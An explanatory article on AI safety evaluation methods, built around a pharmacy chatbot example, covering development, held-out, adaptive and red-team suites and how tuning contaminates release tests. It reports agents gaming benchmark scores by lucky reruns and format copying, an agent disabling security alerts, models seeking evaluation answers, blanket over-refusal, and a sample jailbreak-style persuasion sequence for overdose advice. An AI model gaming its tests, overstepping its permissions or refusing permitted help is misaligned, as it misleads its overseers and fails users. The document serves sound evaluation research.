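# Development, held-out, adaptive and human red-team tests in AI model safety

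## Four kinds of safety test and the question each answers

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when harm is possible. Testers give the model an input, usually a question or instruction in plain language, and judge whether the reply makes harm more or less likely. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run these tests during training and again before release. The results help them decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

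Evidence about a model's safety comes from four kinds of test. Development suites are tests that developers can read and tune the model against. Held-out suites are tests that nobody who shapes the model can see. In an adaptive suite, each input depends on how the model has just responded. Human red teams are people who try to make the model do something harmful, however they can. A 98% pass rate means something different if the developers spent a month fixing failures on those same tests than if they had never seen them, so readers of a safety result need to know which kind of test produced it.

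### What a safety evaluation measures

Much AI testing measures capability. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, separates capability (what a model can do when testers push it to its limit) from propensity (what it tends to do by default). It adds control (whether safety measures still hold when the model tries to get around them). Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) treats safety evaluations as tests of propensity. They measure whether a reply makes harm more likely and how severe that harm would be. One example is a user who asks for the right dose of a drug with no harmful intent but may still be harmed.

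Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a language model, an AI that replies to text with text, to answer questions about medicines. At the counter, an assistant will type the question and pass on the answer. In the chain's app, customers will use the model on their own. A capability test might give the model the pharmacists' licensing exam. A model could pass that exam comfortably and still give a parent a dose of ibuprofen for a child without asking the child's age or weight. A safety evaluation should catch that lapse. The line between capability and safety is not perfectly clean, because a model that doesn't know two medicines interact will also hurt people, even if it has no bad tendency. Anthropic's working question, whether the model did the right thing given a specific input, covers both kinds of failure.

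Doing the right thing also means not refusing everything just to look safe. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks test designers to count both harmful compliance and over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the model should have helped with. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the company's example of a model that declines every question about suicide. It would score well on a test that counts refusals but would leave a person in crisis without help. Similarly, a customer who can't get the pharmacy app to say whether an antihistamine is safe with her blood-pressure tablets will probably take it anyway.

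Before anyone writes a test, the chain needs a threat model, which is a stated list of the harms, actors and settings the tests should cover. Here the harms include overdoses, dangerous combinations, missing advice and delays in seeing a doctor. The actors range from a worried parent to someone hoarding sedatives, and the settings are the counter and the app.

### The parts of a suite

An evaluation suite consists of test items, the procedure for running them, the grader that scores the replies and the rule for passing. Changing the procedure, grader or passing rule can change the score even when the items and the model stay the same.

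In one test item, a customer writes in the app that she has taken two cold-and-flu capsules and asks if she can take paracetamol for her headache. Many cold-and-flu products already contain paracetamol, so a good reply gets her to check what was in the capsules before she takes more. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an item is good if two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict on a reply. If two pharmacists would disagree about a reply to this customer, the item needs rewriting.

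The running procedure covers everything between the item and the reply: which version of the model is tested, what standing instructions the chain has given it, whether the conversation continues after the first answer, and how many times the testers repeat the question, since a model can answer differently each time. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance warns against testing through a bare developer connection when the risk lies in a consumer chatbot, so the chain should run its app questions through the app.

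The grader is the person, rule or model that decides whether a reply passes. A rule in code costs little to run and always gives the same reply the same verdict. But a rule that searches for the word "label" would fail a reply that said "check the packet" and pass one that said "no need to read the label". A second language model, working from written criteria, handles varied wording better, though someone has to check its verdicts against those of human experts. Having a pharmacist read every reply gives the best grading but takes the longest.

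The pass rule turns grades into a result, and different rules can give very different results. Suppose the model handles the capsule question safely 95% of the time and the testers ask it five times. If the rule requires at least one good reply, the model is almost certain to pass. If it requires five, the chance of passing is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. For k independent tries that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which climbs towards 1 as k grows, while the chance that all succeed is p^k, which falls towards 0. One working answer may be enough for a programmer with a coding tool, but a pharmacy needs every answer to be safe because each try stands for a different customer. For the suite as a whole, the chain might require 98% of items to pass and allow no failure on any item where a wrong answer could kill.

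### Where the separation comes from

The habit of keeping some tests apart comes from machine learning. Researchers who build a model split their data three ways. They fit the model on a training set. They compare versions and adjust settings on a validation set, which many call the development set. Then they measure the finished model on a test set that has played no part in any of this. They need that last step because the version that wins on the validation set owes part of its win to luck, or to some quirk of those particular examples, and its score there flatters it. (The names are slippery, and some writers use "validation" and "test" the other way round. What matters is that one set stays out of the work until the end.)

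Unlike the other tests, red teaming comes from the war games of the Cold War, in which American planners gave the colour red to the team that played the Soviet side and tried to beat the plan by thinking like an enemy. Computer security adopted the practice, and organisations pay people to break into their networks and report how they did it. AI developers borrowed the name and use it more broadly. Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety* describes specialists in safety, policy and security who attack a system in a less structured way than its other evaluations allow. Red teaming of AI is still new. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who do this work on large language models, includes six participants with only about two years of experience, and one who describes the work as a hard problem of exploration.

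Machine-learning testing and red teaming make different assumptions about where the next input comes from. A machine-learning test set is a sample of questions like those the model will meet, so its failure rate is an estimate for the rest. An attacker who wants a dangerous answer keeps trying until he gets one, and he may find a weakness that ordinary customers would hit only once in ten thousand questions. A red team's discovery proves that a failure exists but is little evidence of how often those customers will run into it.

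### Definitions, with a test of each kind

A **development suite** is a set of tests whose items and failures the developers may see and use to change the model. The developers wrote the pharmacy suite's 400 questions, including the capsule question, with the chain's pharmacists. When the model fails one, the developers read the reply, work out what went wrong, add training examples or rewrite the standing instructions, and run the suite again. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes this cycle of testing and fixing before a company decides on release.

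A **held-out suite** keeps its items and detailed results hidden from everyone and everything that shapes the model, including training data and automatic tuning tools. For the pharmacy, two pharmacists from outside the project write 600 new questions modelled on real customer questions, store them where the developers have no access, and report a single pass rate. If the launch decision depends partly on that result, the suite is also the **release suite**. A held-out suite loses its value through contamination, which is any influence of its items or results on the model that raises the score above what the model would achieve on unseen cases.

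An **adaptive suite** chooses each new input based on how the model or its safeguards have responded so far. To test the pharmacy's model, a program plays a customer who wants to take more of a sedating medicine than the label allows. Each time the model declines, the program tries another story, such as that she is a nurse, that she has lost her prescription, or that her husband takes that much every night. The program stops when it gets the harmful answer or after thirty messages, and the testers record how often it succeeds and how quickly. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues for adaptive tests because fixed tests can lag behind new models and new styles of attack. It treats adaptive tests as a complement to fixed tests, which still provide the baseline.

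A **human red team** is a group of people who deliberately look for harmful behaviour in a model and are free to choose what to try. The pharmacy gives a counter assistant, a community nurse and a man who manages his mother's eleven prescriptions two weeks to test the model. The counter assistant notices that when there is a queue, she reads out only the first line of each answer, while the model tends to put the warning in the last line. The fixed suites would have missed this because a grader who reads those replies to the end passes every one.

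Large developers already mix these methods. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes OpenAI and Google DeepMind running automated tests alongside red teaming. Published results can be hard to interpret, though. *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the safety documents for a new Google model, quotes the statement that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds" and complains that there was no way to tell what some scores meant. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what an evaluation measured and what claims that supports. The answers depend a good deal on who wrote the tests and who saw them.

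| Kind of evidence | Who writes the tests | Who sees them | What feeds back into the model | How often testers can run it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development suite | Developers, often with experts in the field | The developers | Items, replies and failures, in full | After every change | Did the last change fix the known failures without causing new ones? |
| Held-out suite | People outside the development team | Its writers and whoever runs it | Ideally nothing beyond an overall result | Sparingly, since each result tells the developers a little | How often does the model fail on cases nobody tuned it for? |
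| Adaptive suite | Testers set the goal; a program or a person writes each input during the run | Whoever runs it, and the developers if they get the transcripts | Often the successful attacks, as training material | Repeatedly, within the budget for computing or staff | Can someone who keeps adjusting get a harmful reply, and how much effort does it take? |
| Human red team | The red-teamers, as they go | The red team, then the readers of its report | Usually the findings, in detail | A few times per release, because it uses up people's time | What harms did nobody think to test for? |

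The rows overlap. "Held-out" describes who has seen a test and "adaptive" describes how its inputs are produced, so the pharmacy could keep an adaptive suite secret from its developers. A human red team also adapts to what the model does, but unlike the program with the sedative story, its members can drop the sedatives altogether and look at the queue instead.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the nurse on the red team types a question that gets the model to recommend a dangerous dose, and the testers save her wording and give it to every later version of the model. Although a person wrote the prompt, this is no longer a red-team test, because nobody is searching for new failures and the input stays the same whatever the model replies. The prompt is now part of a development suite, since the developers have presumably read the nurse's report. This is a good use of her work, and Anthropic's guide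 to testing agents recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

The pass rate on such items can mislead, however. Martin (2026) points out in *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* that cases chosen because the current model fails them sample that model's weak spots, and the next model's may be different. The pass rate can also rise when the model hasn't changed. Suppose the red team saves 100 prompts that each draw a harmful reply 30% of the time and happened to draw one on the day. If the team runs them again on the same model, about 70 will pass, and someone could report that as a rise from 0% to 70%. If the nurse's prompt was really a six-message conversation, replaying it may not make sense, because her fourth message answered a reply that the new model may never give.

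In the other case, the 600 held-out questions stay locked away and no developer has read one. But at a meeting, one of the outside pharmacists mentions that the model does badly on children's doses by weight. The training team writes 2,000 examples on children's doses, and the pass rate goes from 91% to 97%. The suite is no longer held out, because a detailed result has reached people who shape the model. On children's doses it now works as a development suite, though the access log would not show it. The model has probably improved on that topic. But the team worked on a weakness the suite had revealed and not on weaknesses the 600 questions miss, so 97% probably overstates how well the model does on customers' questions overall.

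Taken strictly, the definition would disqualify almost any suite after its first use, since even "it failed" is information. Google allows only "high-level insights" from its assurance evaluations back into training, so it accepts some leakage in order to learn anything from them. The line between a high-level insight and a detailed result is a matter of judgement, but a workable rule is to ask whether the team could write targeted training examples from what it heard. It could if told "children's doses by weight", but not if told only an overall rate of 91%. If the team has heard such a detail, the chain can still fix the problem by moving its questions about children into the development suite and asking the outside pharmacists for new ones.

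## Development suites: tests that developers may tune against

### The tuning loop

Developers run a development suite many times while building a model, and they change the model a little after each run. They might put each of the pharmacy chain's 400 questions to the model five times and have the grader mark all 2,000 replies. Suppose the model gives at least one failing reply to 44 of the questions.

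Someone then reads the failures and sorts them by cause. The grader was wrong on six of the 44 questions, and another five are so vague that the pharmacists disagree about the right answer. The model was at fault on the other 33. It gave a child's dose without asking about age or weight on 15, overlooked a second source of paracetamol on 10, and refused a reasonable request on 8. Sorting is harder with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. Developers have to decide whether such an agent disregards safety controls or reads instructions too broadly, since the two faults need different training.

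Next the developers write training data for each group of faults. For the paracetamol group, the pharmacists might write fifty good replies and have a language model turn them into a thousand, with different products, symptoms and spellings. If every example mentioned cold-and-flu capsules, the model might learn the answer to that one question but not learn to ask what else the customer has taken. Sometimes adding a line to the standing instructions fixes the fault without retraining.

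After retraining the model, the developers rerun all 400 questions, including those it used to pass. Business Standard, reporting on Anthropic's recommendations of November 2026, distinguishes observational tests of how a model behaves from causal tests of whether a particular change altered its behaviour. The second run is a causal test only if everything else has stayed the same. Ryan notes that even switching from open questions to multiple choice, or reordering the answer options, can change a score. If the team also rewrote the grader's criteria between runs, it should regrade the old replies before comparing the results.

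A higher total score can hide new failures. Suppose 20 questions go from fail to pass and eight go from pass to fail. The total rises by 12, yet the eight new failures may be more dangerous than the 20 old ones. Developers therefore check individual items as well as the total, and they keep old failures as regression tests, which they rerun on every later version in case the faults return. OpenAI often builds a fixed set of tasks when it finds a new kind of failure, then tracks the results across model generations. One run per item is too few because it will usually miss a fault that appears in 30% of replies. Ten runs will miss the same fault only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028).

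Running some suites is risky. Developers may switch off a model's safeguards to see how it behaves without them, and a model with internet access can then act outside the test. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access.

### Why both kinds of error need a score

Tuning moves a model towards whatever the grader rewards, and refusing is the easiest way to avoid a harmful reply. If the pharmacy's developers train the model on hundreds of examples of declining to discuss overdoses, it may also decline when a mother types that her toddler has just swallowed two of her tablets. The model should tell her to get emergency advice immediately.

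Anthropic's example of the model that refuses every question about suicide shows the same fault. In Ryan's report, the company calls declining to engage with a user in crisis "itself, a failure". Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes an earlier, milder version of the problem, in which models scored zero for bias because they weren't answering the questions.

A single average can hide over-refusal. Suppose 300 of the pharmacy's questions invite a harmful reply and the other 100 sound risky but are harmless. If the grader counts every refusal in the first group as a pass, a model that refuses everything passes all of the first group and none of the second, for an overall pass rate of 75%. Reporting the two rates separately exposes the problem. A team that wants one number can use the geometric mean, √(h × b), where h is the share of the first group that the model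 handles safely and b is the share of the second group that it answers. A model that refuses everything scores √(1 × 0) = 0.

Two rates aren't enough if the grader checks only whether the model refused or complied. Anthropic says a flat refusal is rarely the right response to a sensitive question in biology or cybersecurity. It wants models to help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold the operational details that would make an attack possible. Business Standard gives the example of a model that explains how organisations can defend against a cyberattack but not how to carry one out. The pharmacy's criteria for the toddler question should likewise list what the reply must contain, such as where to call at once, and what it must leave out, such as advice to wait and see.

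### Subject experts and the check on the grader

Developers can't write those criteria alone. Anthropic recommends that technical researchers work out how to sample and score the replies, while subject experts identify realistic risks and decide what a good reply looks like. Depending on the harm, the experts may be psychologists, biologists or political scientists. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance recommends involving them particularly when a reply is borderline between pass and fail. For example, a programmer would probably pass a reply that gives the correct adult dose but doesn't ask about liver disease.

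The experts also have to check the grader, which is often another language model. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that such graders can overlook harmful information, favour longer replies or prefer models from their own developer. A grader may also mark a reply as safe because it includes a warning, even if it still contains harmful information. This error does more damage in a tuning loop than in a one-off test, because the developers keep whichever changes raise the score. If the pharmacy's grader passes anything with a warning in it, the model will learn to add warnings to replies that give dangerous doses.

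To check the grader, the pharmacists mark a sample of replies without seeing its verdicts, and the developers compare the two sets of marks. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance recommends that evaluators report the agreement, consider using a different model for grading from the one under test, and read some transcripts by hand. But a poor grader can still have a high overall agreement rate. If 20 of 200 sampled replies are unsafe, a grader that passes everything agrees with the pharmacists 90% of the time and catches none of the unsafe replies. Reporting the share of unsafe replies the grader catches and the share of safe ones it wrongly fails is more useful. The pharmacists should repeat the check after a few rounds of tuning, since the model's replies will no longer resemble the ones they first marked.

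A grader's agreement with people on one task is a poor guide to its agreement on another. When Anthropic tested how well a model judges proposals for AI safety research, the model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. Judging a research proposal is much less clear-cut than spotting a missing question about a child's weight, so the pharmacy needs to measure how often its own grader agrees with people.

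### What public datasets leave out

A team need not write every item itself, because researchers have published many safety datasets. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 144, 113 (78.5%) are in English only and ten are in Chinese only. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one single-language dataset each. One dataset covers 106 languages, but its creators machine-translated the test cases from English. Translating a question doesn't change who would ask it or how. A Polish customer at the pharmacy may ask about Apap, a Polish brand of paracetamol, but a question translated from English would probably not mention it.

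Few of the datasets come from natural use of a model. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Language models generated all the items in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older ones, so a team that tunes on one public dataset and tests on another may be using some of the same questions for both.

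Developers seem to use only a small part of this material. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier version of the review, which found that only 12 of 102 safety benchmarks (published evaluation suites) had appeared in evaluations of leading models as of March 2024. The final review also describes current practice as highly idiosyncratic. It looked at model release publications and popular benchmarks, so it would have missed datasets that companies use privately during development. It shows that readers can rarely compare two companies' published safety scores, because the companies often haven't run the same tests.

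### When machines do the tuning

In the pharmacy example, people sort the failures and decide what to train on. Researchers have begun handing that work to AI agents. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with minimal human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applies the idea to ten kinds of failure and withholds some of the tests from the agents.

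For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and tried again. The researchers call this hill-climbing, because each attempt tries to get higher than the last. They measured progress on each benchmark as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

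closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that starts at 40% and reaches 70%, where 100% is perfect, has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed across three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any benchmark at its starting score got zero overall.

| Test | What the agents could see | What the researchers used it for | Result |
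|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing benchmarks, three to five per failure | Their names, the starting scores and the scores after each attempt, but no test questions | The target for tuning | Scores rose for all ten failures |
| Capability benchmarks | Whether the method passed | Disqualifying methods that made the model less capable | The reported methods largely preserved capability |
| Held-out benchmark | Nothing; the agents' briefing never mentioned it | Testing whether the gains carried over, then choosing a method for the Petri test | The top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures |
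| Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with the model | No results | A final test | The chosen method beat the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length |

The agents had less information than the pharmacy's developers, who can read every question the model fails. The held-out results are good evidence that the improvements extended beyond the benchmarks the agents tuned on. They are weaker evidence that the models became safe, since a model can beat its untrained version and still fail often. Using several benchmarks also mattered, because the result did not generalise when the agents tuned on only one.

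According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers submitted ideas without a chance to revise them after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards.

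Some agents also tried to raise the score without improving the model. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating and excluded them. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, and in ten it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for the failure it targeted. A human team could make either mistake without meaning to cheat, for instance by rerunning a suite until the score looks right.

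In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tuned an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 directly against Petri. The tuned model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because of this tuning, the 65% is a development score and is weaker evidence about unseen cases than the Petri results in the main experiment. The researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The capability checks on the small models covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions but didn't measure over-refusal directly, so some of the small models' improvement at resisting harmful requests could have come from refusing too much.

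### Known failures and unseen ones

The study's blog post is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better because each held-out benchmark used new questions to test for a failure the researchers had already named. A failure nobody has named has no benchmark, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, the agents would have nothing to tune against.

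The pharmacy's score has the same limit. Suppose known kinds of fault affect 4% of customers' questions, and undiscovered kinds affect another 3%. Tuning cuts the known faults to 0.5% but doesn't change the others. The true failure rate halves, from 7% to 3.5%, which is a real gain for customers. But the development suite contains only the known kinds, so its score may be close to perfect while the model still mishandles 3.5% of questions. With a sound grader and training examples that don't simply repeat the test items, a rising score is good evidence that the developers are fixing the faults they know about, but not that other faults are rare.

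Results from outside the companies are consistent with this. The research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in mental health crises and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes handled creative writing and roleplay about suicide poorly. Tuning on the obvious cases first would produce this pattern, although Transluce's results don't establish what the developers tuned on.

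A score can also rise because the suite is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice could leave researchers confident in a model that is still unsafe. If the pharmacists' criteria contain an outdated maximum dose, each round of tuning will make the model more likely to recommend that dose, and the pass rate will go up. Checking the grader against the same pharmacists won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to check the criteria against current prescribing guidance.

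## How tuning against a release suite contaminates it

The pharmacy's developers may tune against their own 400 questions, but the chain uses the pass rate on the outside pharmacists' 600 to estimate how the model will handle customers' untested questions. The estimate goes wrong when those 600 questions, or the model's results on them, shape the model. This can happen in at least seven ways, most of which don't require cheating.

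### How the suite leaks into the model

In the simplest case, the developers add the 600 questions to the training data, paired with good replies. The score then measures how well the model recalls those replies. The model may also have become safer with other customers, but the developers can't tell from the score.

Developers who would never train on the release questions themselves may still train on close copies. For example, a developer might ask a language model to reword each question the pharmacy model failed, or to write a thousand conversations like it. A filter that searches the training data for exact matches would then find nothing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can use a small sample of a test's prompts to generate similar training data, or to decide how much of each kind of data to use. The score then measures how well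 the model handles questions similar to the release questions, and customers who ask less similar questions may see no benefit.

A team can also contaminate the suite without further training, by using it to choose between versions. Suppose training produces eight versions of the model, all about equally good, and the team runs each on the 600 questions and ships the one with the highest score. Or suppose it tries a dozen settings of a filter, here a separate program that blocks unsafe replies, and keeps the best. In both cases the winning score reflects luck as well as quality, and the luck grows with the number of versions tried.

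Sometimes developers change the marking rather than the model. Suppose the model passes 546 of the 600 questions, or 91%, and the developers ask for a second look at the 54 failures. The pharmacists find that the grader was wrong about 12 of them, so the score rises to 93%. But nobody rechecked the passes. If the grader also passed 12 unsafe replies by mistake, the original 91% was correct and the new score is too high. Lowering the pass mark after seeing the result similarly favours release. In both cases, the result reflects how far the testers have fitted their rules to replies they already had.

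The choice of test settings can also change the result. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack against one small model under several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests the model eventually fulfilled under attack, ranged from 71% to 85%. A team that picks its settings after seeing such results can report the more flattering figure without saying anything false.

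People also pass on test results in conversation or when they change jobs. The outside pharmacist who mentioned children's doses at a meeting revealed a weakness without showing anyone a test question. A tester may also join the training team, or a manager may ask whether anyone has looked at blood thinners. The score then mixes topics the model was tuned on after somebody mentioned them with topics it wasn't tuned on, and a reader can't tell them apart.

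If the pharmacists publish their questions, the suite can become contaminated without anyone at the company tuning against it. Developers train language models on text from the web, and Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, regard it as inevitable that public test data ends up in that text. A later model's score will then measure a mix of memory and behaviour in unknown proportions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and list this contamination among the risks. They found that 170 of the 210 test only for known kinds of harm, typically with predetermined prompts, which are the easiest kind of item to memorise.

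Researchers have tried to correct contaminated scores by changing how a model picks its words, so that it can't simply recite a memorised answer. They usually check these corrections by comparing total scores. Hou and colleagues compared results question by question and concluded that earlier methods had restored much less of the model's real performance than their inventors believed. Writing new questions looks more dependable than correcting the score on old ones.

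A model with tools may also find the answers while the test is running. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes how it runs a coding test in which a model must fix an old bug in a public software project. Epoch blocks internet access and deletes the project's later history, which contains the human programmers' fix. Otherwise the score could measure how well the model searches. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that OpenAI models became focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to reach information about the evaluation itself, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. In the pharmacy's test, it is fine for the model to look up the official dosing guidance if it can do the same for customers, but not to look up the pharmacists' marking criteria.

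### The argument, premise by premise

The case against tuning on a release suite has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The release score stands for how the model behaves on unseen cases.
2. Tuning keeps a change because it improves the results on these items.
3. Changes kept for that reason help these items more than they help unseen cases.
4. So, after tuning, the score overstates how safe the model is on unseen cases.

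The first premise describes how people use the score. In Ryan's report, Anthropic says that calling a model safer than its predecessor means "it scored better on a set of evals someone built". The chain has no interest in those 600 questions for their own sake. It wants to know about the customers who will turn up next month. (If the questions were never much like theirs, the score misleads without any tuning.)

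The second premise is close to a definition of tuning, but it does separate tuning from merely running the test. If developers update the model because the national dosing guidance has changed, and would have done so whatever the release score was, rerunning the suite afterwards does little harm. But a team is tuning if it fails the release test, then adjusts the model and tries again until it passes, even if it calls every attempt a release test.

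The argument depends most on its third premise. Suppose a change raises the pass rate by r on the release questions and by u on unseen ones. After a series of changes, the score overstates the model's safety by the sum of r − u over the changes the team kept. We can expect r to be larger than u for two reasons. Training can teach the model something about the questions themselves, such as their wording or the particular drugs in them. Also, r is a noisy measurement, so a team that keeps whatever raises the score will keep some changes that raised it only by chance.

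The model first scores 91%, with 54 failures. The developers train on those failures until only six remain, which raises the score to 99%. In the worst case, the model has learned only how to answer those particular questions, and it still mishandles about 9% of what customers ask, while the chain expects 1%.

### When tuning generalises

The third premise can also be false. Perhaps most of the 54 failures came from one bad habit, answering questions about children without asking for age or weight, and training fixed it everywhere. Then u is nearly as large as r, and the 99% is roughly right. This kind of improvement may work better in safety than in, say, mathematics, because one good habit covers many questions. But a model can also learn to be careful only when a question sounds like the ones in training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agents' gains carried over when the agents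 tuned on several benchmarks but not when they tuned on one.

A fresh suite would show which has happened. The outside pharmacists write another 600 questions in the same way as the first, and the testers run both suites on the model as it was before tuning and as it is now. The results might look like this:

| Version of the model | Original 600 questions | Fresh 600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 91% | 90% |
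| After tuning, if it learned only the original questions | 99% | 90% |
| After tuning, if some of the improvement carried over | 99% | 94% |
| After tuning, if nearly all of it carried over | 99% | 98% |

Without the older version, the testers couldn't tell whether a fall from 99% to 94% came from contamination or harder questions. They also need to allow for chance. With 600 questions, a measured 94% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so they couldn't distinguish the last row from perfect generalisation.

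All three outcomes produce the same 99% score on the original suite. After tuning, the suite therefore can't distinguish a safer model from one that has learned the suite's questions. This conclusion is weaker than the fourth line of the argument, but it holds even where the third premise fails. The developers may well be right that their fix is general, but they need to test the model on other questions to prove it.

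### Picking winners on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a well-documented case of choosing versions by score. On this public website, anyone can type a prompt, compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. Singh and colleagues combined records of two million comparisons and audited 243 models from 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers could test several unreleased versions at once and publish only one score. Meta had 27 versions on the site leading up to its Llama 4 release.

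The statistical objection doesn't depend on any difference between the versions. If ŝₖ is the measured score of version k, and there are N equally good versions whose scores contain some chance, then

E[max(ŝ₁, …, ŝ_N)] > E[ŝₖ]

which means that the best of several noisy scores is higher, on average, than any one of them. To demonstrate this on the live site, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between.

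LMArena, which runs the site, correctly points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error on those two scores overlap. Because they overlap, publishing only the higher score inflates the developer's ranking, moving it past four rivals without a better model.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and give inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the scores would vary, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual rating scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes against the lower-rated model, and an 11-point lead means winning just under 52%.

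LMArena also says that the gain fades, because a released model keeps collecting votes on new prompts. For models released after more than ten parallel tests, it promised to label scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This is a good answer for a site whose visitors keep supplying new prompts, but the pharmacy has no such supply. If one version of its model happens to suit the 600 questions, rerunning them will keep producing the same inflated score. The programmer Simon Willison was unimpressed by an earlier reply from LMArena, that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. A developer that has seen all the scores can still choose which model to release.

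Singh and colleagues also tested what happens when developers train on Arena data. They trained three copies of a small language model, taking none, 30% or 70% of the training data from the Arena. They then tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with another language model as the judge. The win rate against the same comparison model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The copies' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra Arena data did not improve them.

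LMArena replies that the result can't show how far a model would climb the real ranking, because the test used a fixed set of 500 prompts and a machine judge instead of the live site. The result is also hard to read as proof that the gains were hollow, because MMLU measures something quite different from conversation, and a model could become much better at what Arena visitors ask without knowing any more facts. The researchers treat ArenaHard as held out. If it is, the gains did reach unseen prompts, though only prompts of the same sort. The third premise therefore needs to be stated for a particular kind of unseen case. This training might satisfy someone choosing a model for Arena visitors, but a person choosing one for pharmacy customers would learn very little from the higher score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the training experiment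 used Cohere's own model and doesn't depend on claims about rivals.

### Public answers in a coding test

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the coding test that Epoch runs with the later history removed. The coding test contains 500 bugs from public software projects. For each bug, a model reads a description and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model can't see.

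OpenAI began with 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, most often a test that insisted on some detail the description never mentioned, such as the exact name of a new function. (OpenAI picked these problems for their difficulty, so the share among all 500 is probably lower.)

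The faulty tests helped detect contamination. A programmer working only from the description would be unlikely to guess the function's name, so a model that gets it right has probably seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model drew on the software's release notes in its written reasoning to supply an option that the tests required but the description didn't.

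OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for 15 turns each, to see what they had memorized. Each model reproduced either the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

This is strong evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the audit can't determine how much of that gain came from better programming and how much from memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

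### What is known about safety suites

Neither case concerns safety, since Chatbot Arena measures which replies people prefer and the coding test measures capability. The effect of picking the luckiest version also applies to safety tests, because it depends only on noisy scores. Memorisation may work differently, because a model has to remember a particular fix to pass a coding problem by recall, while many safety items require only a refusal. A model could pass those by learning to recognise the style of the published prompts, which is probably easier.

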